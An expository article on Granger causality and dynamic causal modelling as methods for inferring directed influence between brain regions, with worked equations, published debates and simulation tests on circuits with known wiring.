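# Mechanistic and statistical causal explanation of neural systems, in brains and in trained artificial networks

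## Three meanings of "this part drives that part"

Causal models of neural systems describe mathematically how activity in one part of a brain influences activity in another. Neuroscientists build most of them from recordings, because changing activity directly inside a human brain is difficult and often not an option. Two widely used families of methods are Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling (DCM). Granger causality measures how much one signal's past improves the prediction of a second signal, beyond what the second signal's own past provides. DCM models the influence with equations for neural activity that no instrument measures directly, and fits those equations to the recordings. Researchers often report the results of both in the same words, saying that one region "drives" or "influences" another.

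Suppose a person is watching a screen for a faint target, after a cue has shown where it will appear. During the wait, a region of the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, is active together with a region of the visual cortex behind it, and a researcher says that the parietal region drives the visual one. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) describes a real experiment of this type, in which Granger causality from parietal to occipital (visual) areas predicted how well people performed. The researcher's claim could be about forecasting the visual region's activity from the parietal region's, about the equations that govern the two regions, or about what would happen if someone stimulated the parietal cortex. Evidence for one of these claims need not be evidence for the others.

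### What the instruments record

When neurons in a brain region become more active, blood flow there rises, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the resulting change in blood oxygenation, known as the BOLD signal. The blood response spreads a brief burst of neural activity over several seconds, and the scanner samples it at intervals that are long compared with the neural events. The measurement is also coarse, since each region in a typical analysis comprises millions of neurons, as Razi and Friston (2016) point out in *The connected brain*. The main difficulty for working out what drives what is that the delay between neural activity and blood response differs from region to region. If blood responds faster in the visual cortex than in the parietal cortex, the visual signal can rise first even though the parietal neurons fired first.

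Researchers dispute how closely the BOLD signal follows metabolism. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reported small volumes of cortex in which the signal and oxygen consumption changed in opposite directions. The extent of the mismatch is uncertain because about 77% of the volumes cannot be classified either way once the variability of the oxygen estimates is taken into account. Among the rest, increases in the signal mostly match increases in oxygen use, and mismatches are more common where the signal falls.

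Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical potentials at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the accompanying magnetic fields. Both track neural activity without a lag and at a fine time scale, but they locate its sources poorly. The tissues of the head conduct current, so each EEG sensor picks up a mixture of many sources and each source reaches many sensors. Two scalp signals can therefore resemble each other because both pick up the same patch of cortex.

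Electrodes inside the brain record closest to the neurons. They pick up either the local field potential, which is the summed electrical activity of the tissue around the tip, or the spikes of individual cells. But implanting them requires surgery, and they cover few sites.

Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues (2011), in *Effective connectivity*, relate neural activity to data through an observation equation, which converts hidden neural states into the recorded signal and adds instrument noise. A hidden state is a quantity in the model that nobody measures directly, such as the average activity of a cell population. They think researchers may be able to skip the equation and treat the recording as the neural state itself when the data come from electrodes in the tissue. They consider this inappropriate for EEG, which blurs activity in space, and fMRI, which blurs it in time.

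### Anatomical, functional and effective connectivity

Anatomical connectivity is the physical wiring between neurons, made up of axons bundled into tracts. It changes over development and ageing but stays roughly fixed over the hours of an experiment. *Inferring correlations associated to causal interactions in brain signals using autoregressive models* explains that microscopy of stained tissue can show which way a connection runs, whereas diffusion imaging, which estimates tracts in a living brain from the movement of water, shows only that a link exists.

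Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between measured signals. Correlation is the simplest case, and it has no direction. Measures that relate one signal to another signal's past give directed functional connectivity, and Friston and colleagues name Granger causality as the prime example. They define effective connectivity as the influence that one neural system exerts over another. This influence holds between hidden states, always has a direction, and exists only relative to an explicit generative model, which states how the data were produced and can therefore simulate them.

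Razi and Friston describe effective connectivity as a parameter of a model meant to explain the functional connectivity in the data. A researcher can derive the correlations between signals from a complete generative model but, they note, cannot derive the model from the correlations in the same way.

Anatomy alone does not establish either functional or effective connectivity. A tract makes an influence possible, but its presence does not show whether the influence is at work during a given task. Aertsen and Gerstein (1991), in *Dynamic Aspects of Neuronal Cooperativity*, analysed the spikes of eight neurons in a cat's visual cortex while a bar of light swept across its field of view and then, about two seconds later, swept back. After they had corrected for the direct effect of the bar on each cell's firing rate, the groups of cells that fired together still differed between the two directions,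 even though wiring does not change in two seconds. They concluded that effective connectivity is a changeable subset of anatomical connectivity, made up of the connections active enough to detect at the time. The correlations could also have come from unrecorded cells feeding several of the recorded ones, but Aertsen and Gerstein counted such shared input as part of the effective connectivity. Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, are more cautious about anatomy and hold that neither functional nor effective connectivity need map onto it one to one.

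The older literature also uses these terms in other senses. Aertsen and Gerstein treated "functional (or effective) connectivity" as one concept, in contrast to anatomy. *Quantification of Effective Connectivity in the Brain* lists Granger causality among the measures of effective connectivity, where Friston and colleagues would call it functional. Barnett, Barrett and Seth develop and defend Granger methods, but they agree with Friston and colleagues on this point and classify the methods as directed functional connectivity in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience* (2018).

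### Three readings of the sentence

"The parietal region drives the visual region" can mean any of the following.

1. Prediction: the past of the parietal signal helps to predict the visual signal, beyond what the visual signal's own past provides.
2. Equation: the true equations of the system contain a term that carries parietal activity into visual activity.
3. Intervention: if someone changed the parietal activity from outside, the visual activity would change.

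Valdes-Sosa and colleagues make a coarser distinction, between temporal precedence (causes come before their consequences) and physical influence (changing a cause changes its consequences). Physical influence covers both the equation and the intervention meanings, which are kept separate here because a system can satisfy one without the other.

Part A's past activity can help predict part B's even when no term links A to B and intervening on A doesn't affect B. In Razi and Friston's example, a barometer falls before it rains, so its past readings help forecast rain. But barometers don't produce rain, and pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. In the brain, any region that receives an early copy of a signal bound for another region could help predict that region's activity in the same way.

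A term can also appear in the equations without improving prediction. Barrett and Barnett discuss a system of two signals in which the first signal's past completely determines the second. Adding the second signal to a forecast of the first therefore supplies no new information, so the Granger causality from the second to the first is zero whatever coefficient links them. Critics of Granger causality had presented this zero as a failure, but Barrett and Barnett consider it correct because, they argue, a redundant variable has no independent influence. The two sides disagree about which meaning of "drives" a measure of causal influence should capture.

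When a third region is involved, one region can drive another in the intervention sense but not the equation sense, or the reverse. Suppose parietal activity reaches the visual cortex only through the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. No term links the parietal and visual regions directly, but stimulating the parietal region still changes the visual one. Now suppose the parietal region excites the visual region directly and inhibits it equally through the thalamus. There is a direct term, but a sustained change in parietal activity could leave average visual activity unchanged.

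Neuroscientists' ordinary use of "cause" is also ambiguous among these meanings. Barack, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A call for more clarity around causality in neuroscience*, consider an animal that has learned to fear a sound. Many neuroscientists would say that processing in the amygdala, a structure central to fearful memories, causes the fear behaviour and that processing in the ear does not. By "cause" they mean the events that produce the behaviour. If a cause is anything the behaviour depends on, the ear is a cause too, since disabling it would abolish the response to the sound. The intervention reading matches this broader usage, so it admits more causes than many researchers intend. Barack and colleagues recommend that authors say which concept they mean.

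### What the fitted number stands for

Granger causality and DCM both fit models to data, so it is a mistake to distinguish them by saying that the first comes from data and the second from a model. The usual Granger analysis fits a regression that predicts the present value from past values of the signals, and both methods involve choosing between rival models, as Friston and colleagues emphasise. The methods differ in what the resulting number represents.

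DCM aims to estimate a coupling parameter, which measures how strongly one hidden population drives another. If the model is right, the parameter describes something in the brain. Granger analysis uses a regression only to calculate the reduction in prediction error. Barnett and colleagues compare that regression to the straight line behind a correlation coefficient, since nobody who reports a correlation claims that the line is a physical mechanism.

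If a laboratory re-expresses the first signal in microvolts instead of millivolts, every value becomes a thousand times larger, so the regression coefficient that multiplies the signal must become a thousand times smaller to give the same forecast. The Granger causality does not change, because the forecast is as good as before. Barrett and Barnett use this invariance to argue that no single number can measure both the strength of a coupling and the size of its effect on prediction.

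The numbers also concern different variables. DCM estimates couplings between hidden states and uses an observation equation to model how those states produce the recording. A Granger analysis of raw signals implicitly assumes that the recording equals the neural activity, which is tolerable for some electrode data but poor for fMRI. Newer forms of Granger analysis can include an explicit observation equation, so this difference is one of common practice rather than principle.

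### A two-region system

A system of two equations is enough to make the three readings precise:

x(t) = e(t)

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + c·x(t−1) + n(t)

Here t counts equal time steps, and x(t) and y(t) are the activity of the first and second regions at step t. Each is measured as the difference from that region's average, so a negative value means below-average activity.

The first region's activity doesn't depend on its own past or on the second region. At each step it is a new random value e(t), with average zero and variance v. The larger v is, the more widely the activity varies, and if v is zero, the activity stays at zero.

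The second region's activity has three parts. The number a is the share of its own previous activity that it carries forward. With a = 0.5, for example, half survives to the next step. For the activity to settle into a stable pattern, a must lie between −1 and 1. The coupling parameter c is the amount that one unit of activity in the first region adds to the second region one step later. A positive c means excitation, a negative c means inhibition, and c = 0 means no coupling. The last part, n(t), is a random fluctuation that arises in the second region itself. It has average zero and is independent of e(t) and of its own earlier values. Its variance is fixed at 1 so that v can be compared with it.

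The system is a special case of the two-variable model that Granger (1969) used to illustrate his definition in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*. Granger's model lets each variable depend on many past values of both. The reduced version leaves out much that real brains have, most importantly connections in the reverse direction, since most coupling in the brain is reciprocal. It also has no third region and no observation equation, so an observer sees x and y exactly. These omissions are useful because any difference between the meanings that appears in this system cannot be due to a bad instrument or a missing region.

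In this system, x drives y in the prediction sense if past values of x improve a forecast of y that already uses past values of y. x drives y in the equation sense if c differs from zero, and in the intervention sense if setting x to a chosen value, overriding e(t), would change y.

### Where the two ideas come from

In 1956, the mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced the idea of causal influence as improved prediction. Clive Granger, a British econometrician, made it testable. According to *Clive Granger* (Hendry and Teräsvirta, 2013), he arrived at his definition after studying a paper of Wiener's, while thinking about how to describe the connection between two economic series. He had to deal with feedback, because when two quantities may affect each other, a correlation does not show which way the influence runs. Granger adopted Wiener's reliance on time order and based his theory entirely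 on the assumption that the future cannot cause the past.

Granger's definition first compared a forecast that uses all the information in the universe with one that leaves out a single series. He called this "completely unreal" and replaced the universe with a stated set of series. He noted that a series missing from the set can then create spurious causality between two others.

The term "effective connectivity" began in work on spike trains. In 1969, the neurophysiologists George Gerstein and Donald Perkel published a way to chart when two neurons fire close together, relative to each repetition of a stimulus. Aertsen, Gerstein and colleagues made the method quantitative in *Dynamics of Neuronal Firing Correlation* (1989). They calculated how many near-coincidences the stimulus alone would produce, given each neuron's firing rate at each moment, and subtracted that number from the observed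 count. Any remainder suggested that the cells interacted or shared input. The procedure recovered the wiring of a simulated circuit from its spike trains.

They wanted the smallest simple model of neurons that would reproduce the measurements, and Aertsen and Gerstein later described effective connectivity as the simplest circuit diagram that would do so. Aertsen and colleagues acknowledged that spike trains cannot identify a single underlying circuit, and they used a statement of effective connectivity as shorthand for the whole class of circuits that would fit equally well. DCM has the same aim, but it replaces the informal "simplest" with a formal score that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. It also has the same difficulty, because other models could have produced the data even when one model scores best.

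Much of this uncertainty disappears with an artificial neural network. Anyone with the network's files has its exact equations, and can read the activation of every unit without noise or delay and set it to any value. But the files do not contain a description of the computation short enough for a person to understand.

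## Causal influence as improved prediction: Granger causality

Granger causality interprets "x drives y" as "x improves the prediction of y" and measures the improvement. Calculating this requires recordings and a regression, but no theory of how neurons work. Because it needs no such theory, the method is easy to apply, but this is also why most of the arguments about it arise.

### The two regressions

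An analyst first chooses how many past values to use. This number, p, is the model order. The analyst then fits two regressions to the same recording. The reduced regression predicts y from its own past:

y(t) = α₁·y(t−1) + … + αₚ·y(t−p) + r(t)

The full regression adds the past of x:

y(t) = β₁·y(t−1) + … + βₚ·y(t−p) + γ₁·x(t−1) + … + γₚ·x(t−p) + s(t)

In each case the fitting procedure picks the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. The errors left over, r(t) and s(t), are the residuals. The Granger value from x to y is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their variances:

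F(x→y) = ln[var(r) / var(s)]

If the past of x does not improve the prediction of y, the two variances are equal and F is zero. A value of 0.693, which is ln 2, means that adding x halves the error variance. F cannot be negative, because the full regression with every γ set to zero is the reduced regression, so its best fit is at least as good. Swapping x and y gives F(y→x), and when two regions influence each other, both values can be positive.

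In a recording of finite length, the extra predictors always fit some chance pattern, so the estimate is almost never exactly zero. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, note that the estimate follows a known distribution in large samples when the true value is zero, so a researcher can calculate how often chance alone would produce a value as large as the one observed. The standard method assumes that the signals are stationary, meaning that their statistical properties don't change during the recording, and that a linear regression describes them reasonably well.

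### Values for the two-region system

In the two-region system, y(t) = a·y(t−1) + c·x(t−1) + n(t), where x and n take fresh random values at each step, with variances v and 1. Given enough data, the full regression recovers this equation, and its residual is n(t). The reduced regression can also learn the a·y(t−1) part. But it has no information about x(t−1), which affects y for the first time at step t. Its residual is c·x(t−1) + n(t), with variance c²v + 1, so

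F(x→y) = ln(1 + c²v)

| c | v | Error variance without x | Error variance with x | F(x→y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.693 |

F(y→x) is zero in every row, because nothing predicts x.

With the coupling c fixed at 0.5, F triples to 0.693 when x fluctuates more (a larger v). Doubling c instead gives the same value, so F doesn't determine c unless v is also known. This is the simplest case of Stokes's point, in the 2015 doctoral thesis *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, that the measure mixes the dynamics of the sender with those of the channel. F also depends on the square of c, so it is the same for excitation and inhibition of equal strength.

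The formula does not include a. With c = 1 and v = 1, raising a from 0 to 0.9 increases the variance of y from 2 to about 10.5, but F stays at 0.693. The second region's memory amplifies the input from x and the region's own noise equally, so their ratio doesn't change.

The formula depends on x being unpredictable from one step to the next. Suppose x carries forward 0.9 of its previous value, and the variance of e(t) is 0.19, which keeps the total variance of x at 1. With c = 1, the Granger value is now about 0.36, roughly half of what it was. The coupling and the variance of x are the same, but x now changes slowly, so its current value can be roughly estimated from the past of y.

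### A hidden common cause

Now take two regions with no connection between them. A third region, z, produces a fresh random value at each step and sends it to both, and the signal reaches x one step earlier than y:

x(t) = z(t−1) + noise

y(t) = z(t−2) + noise

Suppose z and both noises are independent and each has variance 1. The past of y contains no information about z(t−2), so the reduced regression has an error variance of 2. But x(t−1) equals z(t−2) plus noise. The best forecast estimates z(t−2) as half of x(t−1), which removes half of the variance due to z(t−2) and lowers the error variance to 1.5. The Granger value from x to y is therefore ln(2/1.5) = 0.288, although no connection exists. This is larger than the 0.223 produced by the real connection with c = 0.5 and v = 1.

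More data would not help, because a direct connection with c = 0.5, v = 2, a = 0 and a noise variance of 1.5 in y generates the same variances and lagged correlations. If all the noises are Gaussian, the two systems are observationally equivalent, meaning that no recording of x and y alone can distinguish them. Stimulating x would distinguish them, because y would respond only in the system with the direct connection. Barnett and colleagues, who defend Granger causality, accept that only perturbing a system can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously.

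If the data also include z, conditional Granger causality solves the problem. It adds the past of z to both regressions and then measures how much the past of x improves the prediction beyond that. In the example, both forecasts can now use z(t−2), so each has an error variance of 1 and the value from x to y drops to zero. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) examined the same issue in branching networks, where one node feeds several others, and found that an unconditioned measure produces many false links.

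Conditioning removes only the common causes that were recorded, and it also lowers the Granger values of real connections. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, compared Granger causality with a response measure, defined as the squared coupling times the variance of the source, divided by the noise variance of the receiver (c²v in the two-region system). They proved that, for two variables and a single lag, the proportional increase in prediction error equals the response multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between source and receiver. Adding more variables to the regressions can widen the gap between the two measures but cannot narrow it. In resting-state fMRI from ten people, divided into 80 regions, the Granger measure was on average 39.4% below the response when conditioned on the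 receiver alone, and 73.0% below when conditioned on every other region too. Both figures are relative to a linear model fitted to the same fMRI data, and they measure how much conditioning lowers the Granger measure, not how much of the response was real influence.

### Frequency and information

Much brain activity is rhythmic, and researchers often want to know at which frequencies one region influences another. In the 1980s John Geweke split the Granger value by frequency. The power of y at a given frequency measures how strongly y fluctuates at that rate. Part of this power comes from x, and the rest comes from y's own noise. The spectral Granger value is the logarithm of the ratio of y's total power to the part that comes from its own noise. Barrett and Barnett point out that averaging this value over all the frequencies the recording can resolve gives the ordinary Granger value.

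In the two-region system with unpredictable x, the spectral value is ln(1 + c²v) at every frequency. If a is 0.9, y drifts slowly and most of its power is at low frequencies, but the spectral values don't show this because x contributes the same share of y's power at each frequency.

Transfer entropy applies the same idea using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The transfer entropy from x to y is the uncertainty about y's next value given y's own past, minus the uncertainty that remains given the past of both signals. Barnett and colleagues proved that if the signals are Gaussian, the Granger value is exactly twice the transfer entropy. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so subtracting one entropy from the other cancels the constant and leaves half the log ratio of the residual variances. A Granger value of 0.693 therefore corresponds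 to half a bit of information per time step.

The equality fails for other kinds of data. If y(t) = x(t−1)² + n(t) and x is symmetric around zero, y rises whenever x moves away from its average in either direction. A linear regression therefore finds no slope and gives a Granger value of zero, whereas the transfer entropy is positive. But transfer entropy is hard to estimate from limited data, and simple methods that sort the values into bins often fail to converge on the correct value. Barnett and colleagues add that for Gaussian data, a nonlinear version of Granger causality detects nothing that the linear version misses, so sensitivity to nonlinearity is a reason to prefer transfer entropy only when the data are not Gaussian.

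### Does the value measure the strength of an influence?

Researchers often draw their results as diagrams with thicker arrows for larger Granger values. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2011), in *Causality Analysis of Neural Connectivity*, argued that this practice is unsound. Their case comes down to four steps:

1. A measure of how strongly one signal drives another should give the first signal's share of everything that produces the second, including the second signal's own past.
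2. Granger causality depends only on the residual variances, so it ignores any part of the driving signal that the receiver's past already predicts.
3. Two systems can therefore have the same Granger value when the driver's share differs greatly.
4. So the Granger value does not measure the strength of causal influence.

Hu and colleagues supported the third step with two systems. In both, the second signal drives the first with a coefficient of −0.99. In one, the first signal also feeds back strongly into the second, so the second varies much more. The Granger value from the second signal to the first is 0.092 in both systems. Their measure, which calculates the share described in the first step, is 0.964 with the feedback and 0.090 without it.

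Another of their examples is weaker. They compared two systems with the same coupling, only one of which has a receiver with memory. They argued that the driver's influence must be smaller in the system with memory because the receiver's own past also contributes, yet the Granger value there was larger, at 4.86 against 4.18. However, that system also has half the noise variance. The receiver's memory has no effect on the Granger value, so the noise accounts for the whole difference.

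Barrett and Barnett accept that Granger values do not track the coefficients, but reject the first step of the argument. They hold that the measure quantifies causal effect, meaning the reduction in prediction error, and was never meant to describe the mechanism. In the feedback example, the second signal's additional swings originate in the first signal's past, so they do not improve a forecast of the first signal that already uses that past. On this view, the equal values are correct. Barrett and Barnett also find it useful to know that some coefficients contribute more to prediction than others, even when the equations are already known.

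The argument from rescaling does not settle the matter, because Hu and colleagues multiply each coefficient by its signal before comparing contributions, so a change of units does not affect their measure either. Adding a multiple of the receiver's signal to the source's changes their measure but not the Granger value. Whether the measure should change again depends on the first step. Someone who wants only the independent information in the source will want a measure that this mixing does not affect, but someone who wants the source's total contribution has no reason to require that.

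In an arrow diagram, the two systems with a value of 0.693 in the table would get equally thick arrows. The thickness would accurately represent predictive gain, but it would be misleading if read as coupling strength.

### The missing receiver

Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis*, raised a statistical objection and a conceptual one. The statistical objection is to the practice of fitting the full and reduced regressions separately. Even if the full regression needs only a few past values, the reduced regression generally needs infinitely many, because it has to recover the omitted signal's contribution from the receiver's own past. A low model order leaves out some of these values and biases the result, while a high one adds so many coefficients that the estimates become erratic and the spectral values can turn negative.

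Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, repeated the simulation. It has three nodes that resonate at 40, 10 and 50 cycles per second (Hz), with influence running from the first to the second and from the second to the third. Fitting the full and reduced models separately gave strongly biased estimates at the true order of 3 and highly variable ones at an order of 20. Faes and colleagues then fitted only the full model and derived the reduced model's error from it mathematically. These estimates followed the true curves closely and stayed near zero where no connection existed. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, obtained the same improvement in 10,000 simulated recordings and pointed out that their widely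 used software already used this method. Stokes and Purdon conceded the point in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al* (2017), but added that many analysts still fit the two models separately.

The conceptual objection is that Granger causality leaves out the dynamics of the receiving region. Stokes and Purdon simulated a sender that resonates at 50 Hz and a receiver that resonates at 10, 30 or 50 Hz. The receiver's activity looks very different in the three cases, but the spectral Granger curve is identical. They argue as follows:

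1. Neuroscientists usually want to explain an effect that they have observed, such as a rhythm in a particular region.
2. The size and frequency of that effect depend partly on the dynamics of the region where it occurs.
3. Granger causality does not depend on those dynamics.
4. So Granger causality cannot explain the effect.

The absence of a from ln(1 + c²v) illustrates the third premise, which nobody in the exchange denied. Faes and colleagues find the independence reasonable, since the measure gives the proportion of the receiver's power that comes from the sender. To get the absolute amount, a researcher can multiply that proportion by the receiver's power at each frequency. In the simulation, this restored the differences between the three receivers. Barnett and colleagues dispute the relevance of the first premise. They say that the search for mechanisms belongs to methods such as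 DCM, while Granger causality measures directed information flow and suits exploratory work without a short list of circuits to compare.

Stokes and Purdon replied that the distinction may not hold in practice, because investigators trying to make sense of their data will tend to read "information flow" as a mechanism anyway. They recommended that papers publish the fitted model along with the causality values, since the values are properties of that model. Their concern has some support. Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, had introduced the method to biologists as a way of inferring the brain's wiring diagram. *Bibliometric Analysis of Granger Causality Studies* describes a study of rehabilitation training as using Granger causality to examine effective connectivity, a term that Barnett and colleagues reserve for mechanistic models.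 Such misreadings are a problem with how people use the measure, not with its definition, but they mean that users need to know how far Granger values diverge from the wiring in realistic circuits.

### Tests on circuits with known wiring

In *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate*, Pelle, Piermaria and colleagues (2026) simulated brain regions as interacting populations of excitatory and inhibitory cells. They chose the connections in the simulation and compared them with the Granger values. Each region had its own rhythm: theta (roughly 4 to 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz), beta (13 to 30 Hz) or gamma (above 30 Hz).

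The Granger values depended heavily on the rhythm. When the researchers increased the strength of a gamma region's connection to a theta region from 20 to 120 in the model's units, the Granger value rose from 0.2 to 2.0 in one software package and from about 0.15 to 1 in another. Strengthening the theta-to-gamma connection had little effect on the theta-to-gamma value, and beyond a coupling of 60 it raised the gamma-to-theta value, even though the gamma-to-theta coupling had not changed. The weak result for theta fits the example of the slowly varying x, whose past added little to predictions based on the receiver's own past.

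They then held both couplings at 80 and varied only the external input to one region. With little input, the region was nearly silent and the Granger value from it was very small. The value grew as the input increased, then abruptly fell to zero when the cells reached their maximum firing rate, because a saturated region sends an almost constant signal and a constant signal cannot improve a forecast. In the two-region system, this would correspond to v shrinking towards zero while c stays the same. A difference in Granger values between two tasks could therefore reflect a change in a region's activity without a change in any connection.

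The simulations also included a common cause, an alpha region that drove both a theta region and a beta region, which were not connected to each other. Unconditional Granger causality found a significant false link from theta to beta once the common coupling reached 40, while the conditional version did so only at 100. One possible reason the conditional version still failed, even with every region recorded, is that a linear regression cannot fully subtract an influence that passes through nonlinear cells. In a network of seven regions with only excitatory connections, the conditional version, corrected for the number of tests, found the true connections in almost every trial and reported a few false ones, while the unconditional version reported many false ones.

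Inhibitory connections produced larger Granger values than comparable excitatory ones. When Pelle and colleagues added six inhibitory links to the seven-region network, the conditional method detected all six in every trial but sometimes missed excitatory links. They caution that the results depend on their model and its settings. They advise comparing Granger values only between recordings made and analysed in the same way, and paying attention to relative changes.

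Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, tested the method on the pyloric network, which drives rhythmic movements in a crab's stomach and is small enough for physiologists to have mapped its connections. Three of its cell types fire in a repeating cycle, PD, then LP, then PY. In recordings from four crabs, Granger causality correctly indicated influences from PD to LP and from LP to PY, but in all four it also indicated one from PY to PD, although no synapse runs in that direction.

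Kispersky and colleagues attributed the false link to the rhythm's regularity. PD cells fire at a predictable interval after PY cells because PD belongs to the circuit's pacemaker, so PY's activity helps predict PD's without affecting it. To check this, they simulated three cells with the same wiring but irregular firing. The value for the nonexistent connection fell to 0.001, indistinguishable from chance, although the method also narrowly failed to detect one of the real connections.

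They then asked whether Granger values at least follow the strength of the synapses. They analysed 84 simulated versions of the circuit, made by running 12 networks at seven temperatures each, with widely varying synapses and cell properties. Synaptic strength explained no more than 5% of the variation in the Granger value for any of the five synapses. They attribute this to compensation, since a strong synapse onto a cell that responds weakly can have the same effect as a weak synapse onto an excitable cell, and the Granger value reflects only the combined result. This is compatible with the absence of *a* from the formula for the two-region system. There, *a* describes how long activity lasts, whereas a cell's excitability changes how much each input affects its activity and would therefore be part of *c*.

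The researchers' choice of networks probably strengthened this result. They selected networks that produced a normal or nearly normal rhythm, so networks whose unusual synapses had no compensation elsewhere were less likely to be included. In their artificial noise signals, where nothing could compensate, Granger values rose with the strength of the imposed relationship. But Srinivasan and Stevens expect compensation to be common in real nervous systems, because animals need circuits that keep working when individual parts change. They think the redundancy of vertebrate brains makes the problem worse.

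A better estimator can remove some of these errors. *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains* presents a method that uses the times of individual spikes, whereas Kispersky and colleagues smoothed the spikes into a continuous firing rate. In a simulation of the pyloric circuit, the method correctly identified which cells' activity depended on which others', given the rest of the circuit. The false link from PY to PD therefore need not be a failure of the predictive approach itself. However, every cell type in the circuit was available for conditioning in this test, which is rarely possible in a brain.

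## Causal influence as a term in a generative model: dynamic causal modelling

In dynamic causal modelling, "the parietal region drives the visual region" is a claim about a coupling parameter in equations for hidden neural activity. Karl Friston, Lee Harrison and Will Penny introduced the method for fMRI in *Dynamic causal modelling* (2003). In *A tutorial on group effective connectivity analysis, part 1* (2019), Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues call it the predominant way to infer effective connectivity from brain imaging.

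The 2003 paper also included the experiment's inputs in the model. The original DCM attributes the brain's responses to inputs whose timing the experimenter knows, such as the appearance of a cue, much as an engineer might study a circuit by applying a known voltage. A standard Granger analysis, by contrast, treats all activity as random fluctuation.

### The state equation

The neural part of DCM for fMRI is

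dx/dt = (A + Σⱼ uⱼBⱼ)x + Cu

Here x is a list of numbers, one for the hidden activity of each region, and dx/dt is how fast each number is changing. The list u contains the experimental inputs. An input uⱼ is typically 1 while a stimulus or condition is on and 0 while it is off. A, Bⱼ and C are matrices, or tables of numbers, and the fit has to estimate them:

- A contains the couplings that hold throughout the experiment. The entry in row i and column k is the strength with which region k drives region i. The entries on the diagonal are negative and make each region's activity decay back to rest.
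- Bⱼ contains the change that input j makes to each coupling. There is one such matrix for each input.
- C contains the direct effect of each input on each region.

Suppose that a cue, u₁, activates the parietal region, and that attention, u₂, strengthens the connection from the parietal region to the visual one. With time in seconds, the equations might be

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.8u₁

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + (0.4 + 0.3u₂)x₁

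The 0.4 belongs to A, the 0.3 to B₂ and the 0.8 to C. While the cue is on, parietal activity settles at 0.8, where its rate of change is zero. Visual activity settles at 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 without attention and at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 with it.

In this form of the model, attention changes the connection from outside, and the equations do not specify which neurons cause the change. *Nonlinear Dynamic Causal Models for fMRI* (Stephan, Kasper and colleagues, 2008) added terms that let the activity of one region change the coupling between two others.

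Couplings in A act continuously, whereas a regression coefficient relates one sample to the next. Friston (2011), in *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality*, gives an example with three regions. The second has no direct connection to the first, but it excites the third, which inhibits the first. Its influence can travel through the third region between two samples, so the regression coefficient from the second region to the first is −0.044 instead of zero. With only two regions, there is no indirect path, so an absent connection always has a coefficient of zero.

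### From neural activity to the recording

The observation part of DCM for fMRI follows a chain of physiological events. Neural activity x produces a signal s that widens the blood vessels, and the signal raises blood flow f:

ds/dt = x − κs − γ(f − 1)

df/dt = s

Flow has a resting value of 1. The number κ sets how quickly the signal fades, and γ sets the strength of the feedback that returns raised flow to rest. Two further equations describe how flow changes the region's blood volume and deoxygenated haemoglobin content, which together determine the BOLD signal. Every region has its own parameters.

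*Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues, 2019) reports that the blood response peaks 3 to 6 seconds after the neurons fire, and that this lag varies between regions, between people and over time. The regional differences could reverse the apparent order of events, but DCM can account for them in its blood-flow parameters instead of its couplings.

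Friston argues that the researcher needn't know the exact physiology, because the neural estimates hardly change when one sufficiently flexible blood-flow model replaces another. But he agrees with his critics that the blood-flow equations can account for far more delay than the neural ones, so fitting the model attributes delays to blood flow. He sees this as protection against inferring a false temporal order. Presumably it also means that a real neural delay would have little effect on the estimated couplings, and that evidence about direction has to come from other sources, such as which regions receive the known inputs.

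For EEG and MEG, the observation equation describes how strongly each source in the brain reaches each sensor, rather than how neural activity changes blood flow. This strength depends on the source's position and orientation, which DCM estimates together with the couplings. Valdes-Sosa and colleagues recommend such joint fitting over the simpler procedure of first estimating the hidden activity and then looking for connections in it, because errors in the first step can be mistaken for connections in the second.

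### Priors, fitting and evidence

Even a small model has many parameters, and a recording alone rarely fixes them all. DCM therefore starts from priors, which are probability distributions that express what the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data. A typical prior for a coupling between regions is a bell curve centred on zero, so an estimate moves away from zero only as far as the data pull it. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data:

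p(θ | data, m) = p(data | θ, m) · p(θ | m) / p(data | m)

θ stands for all the parameters and m for the model. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each set of parameter values given the data. The denominator is the model evidence, the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the prior distribution of the parameters.

Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a realistic model, so DCM uses an approximation called variational Bayes. It replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, usually Gaussian, and adjusts the centre and spread of q to maximise a quantity F:

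F = accuracy − complexity

Accuracy is the average log-probability of the data under q, and complexity measures how far q is from the prior. F, which neuroscientists call the negative free energy, never exceeds the log-evidence, and the gap shrinks as q approaches the true posterior. A single run therefore yields both parameter estimates and an approximate score for the model. By convention, a difference of 3 in log-evidence counts as strong support for the higher-scoring model, because it means the data are about 20 times more probable under that model than under the other.

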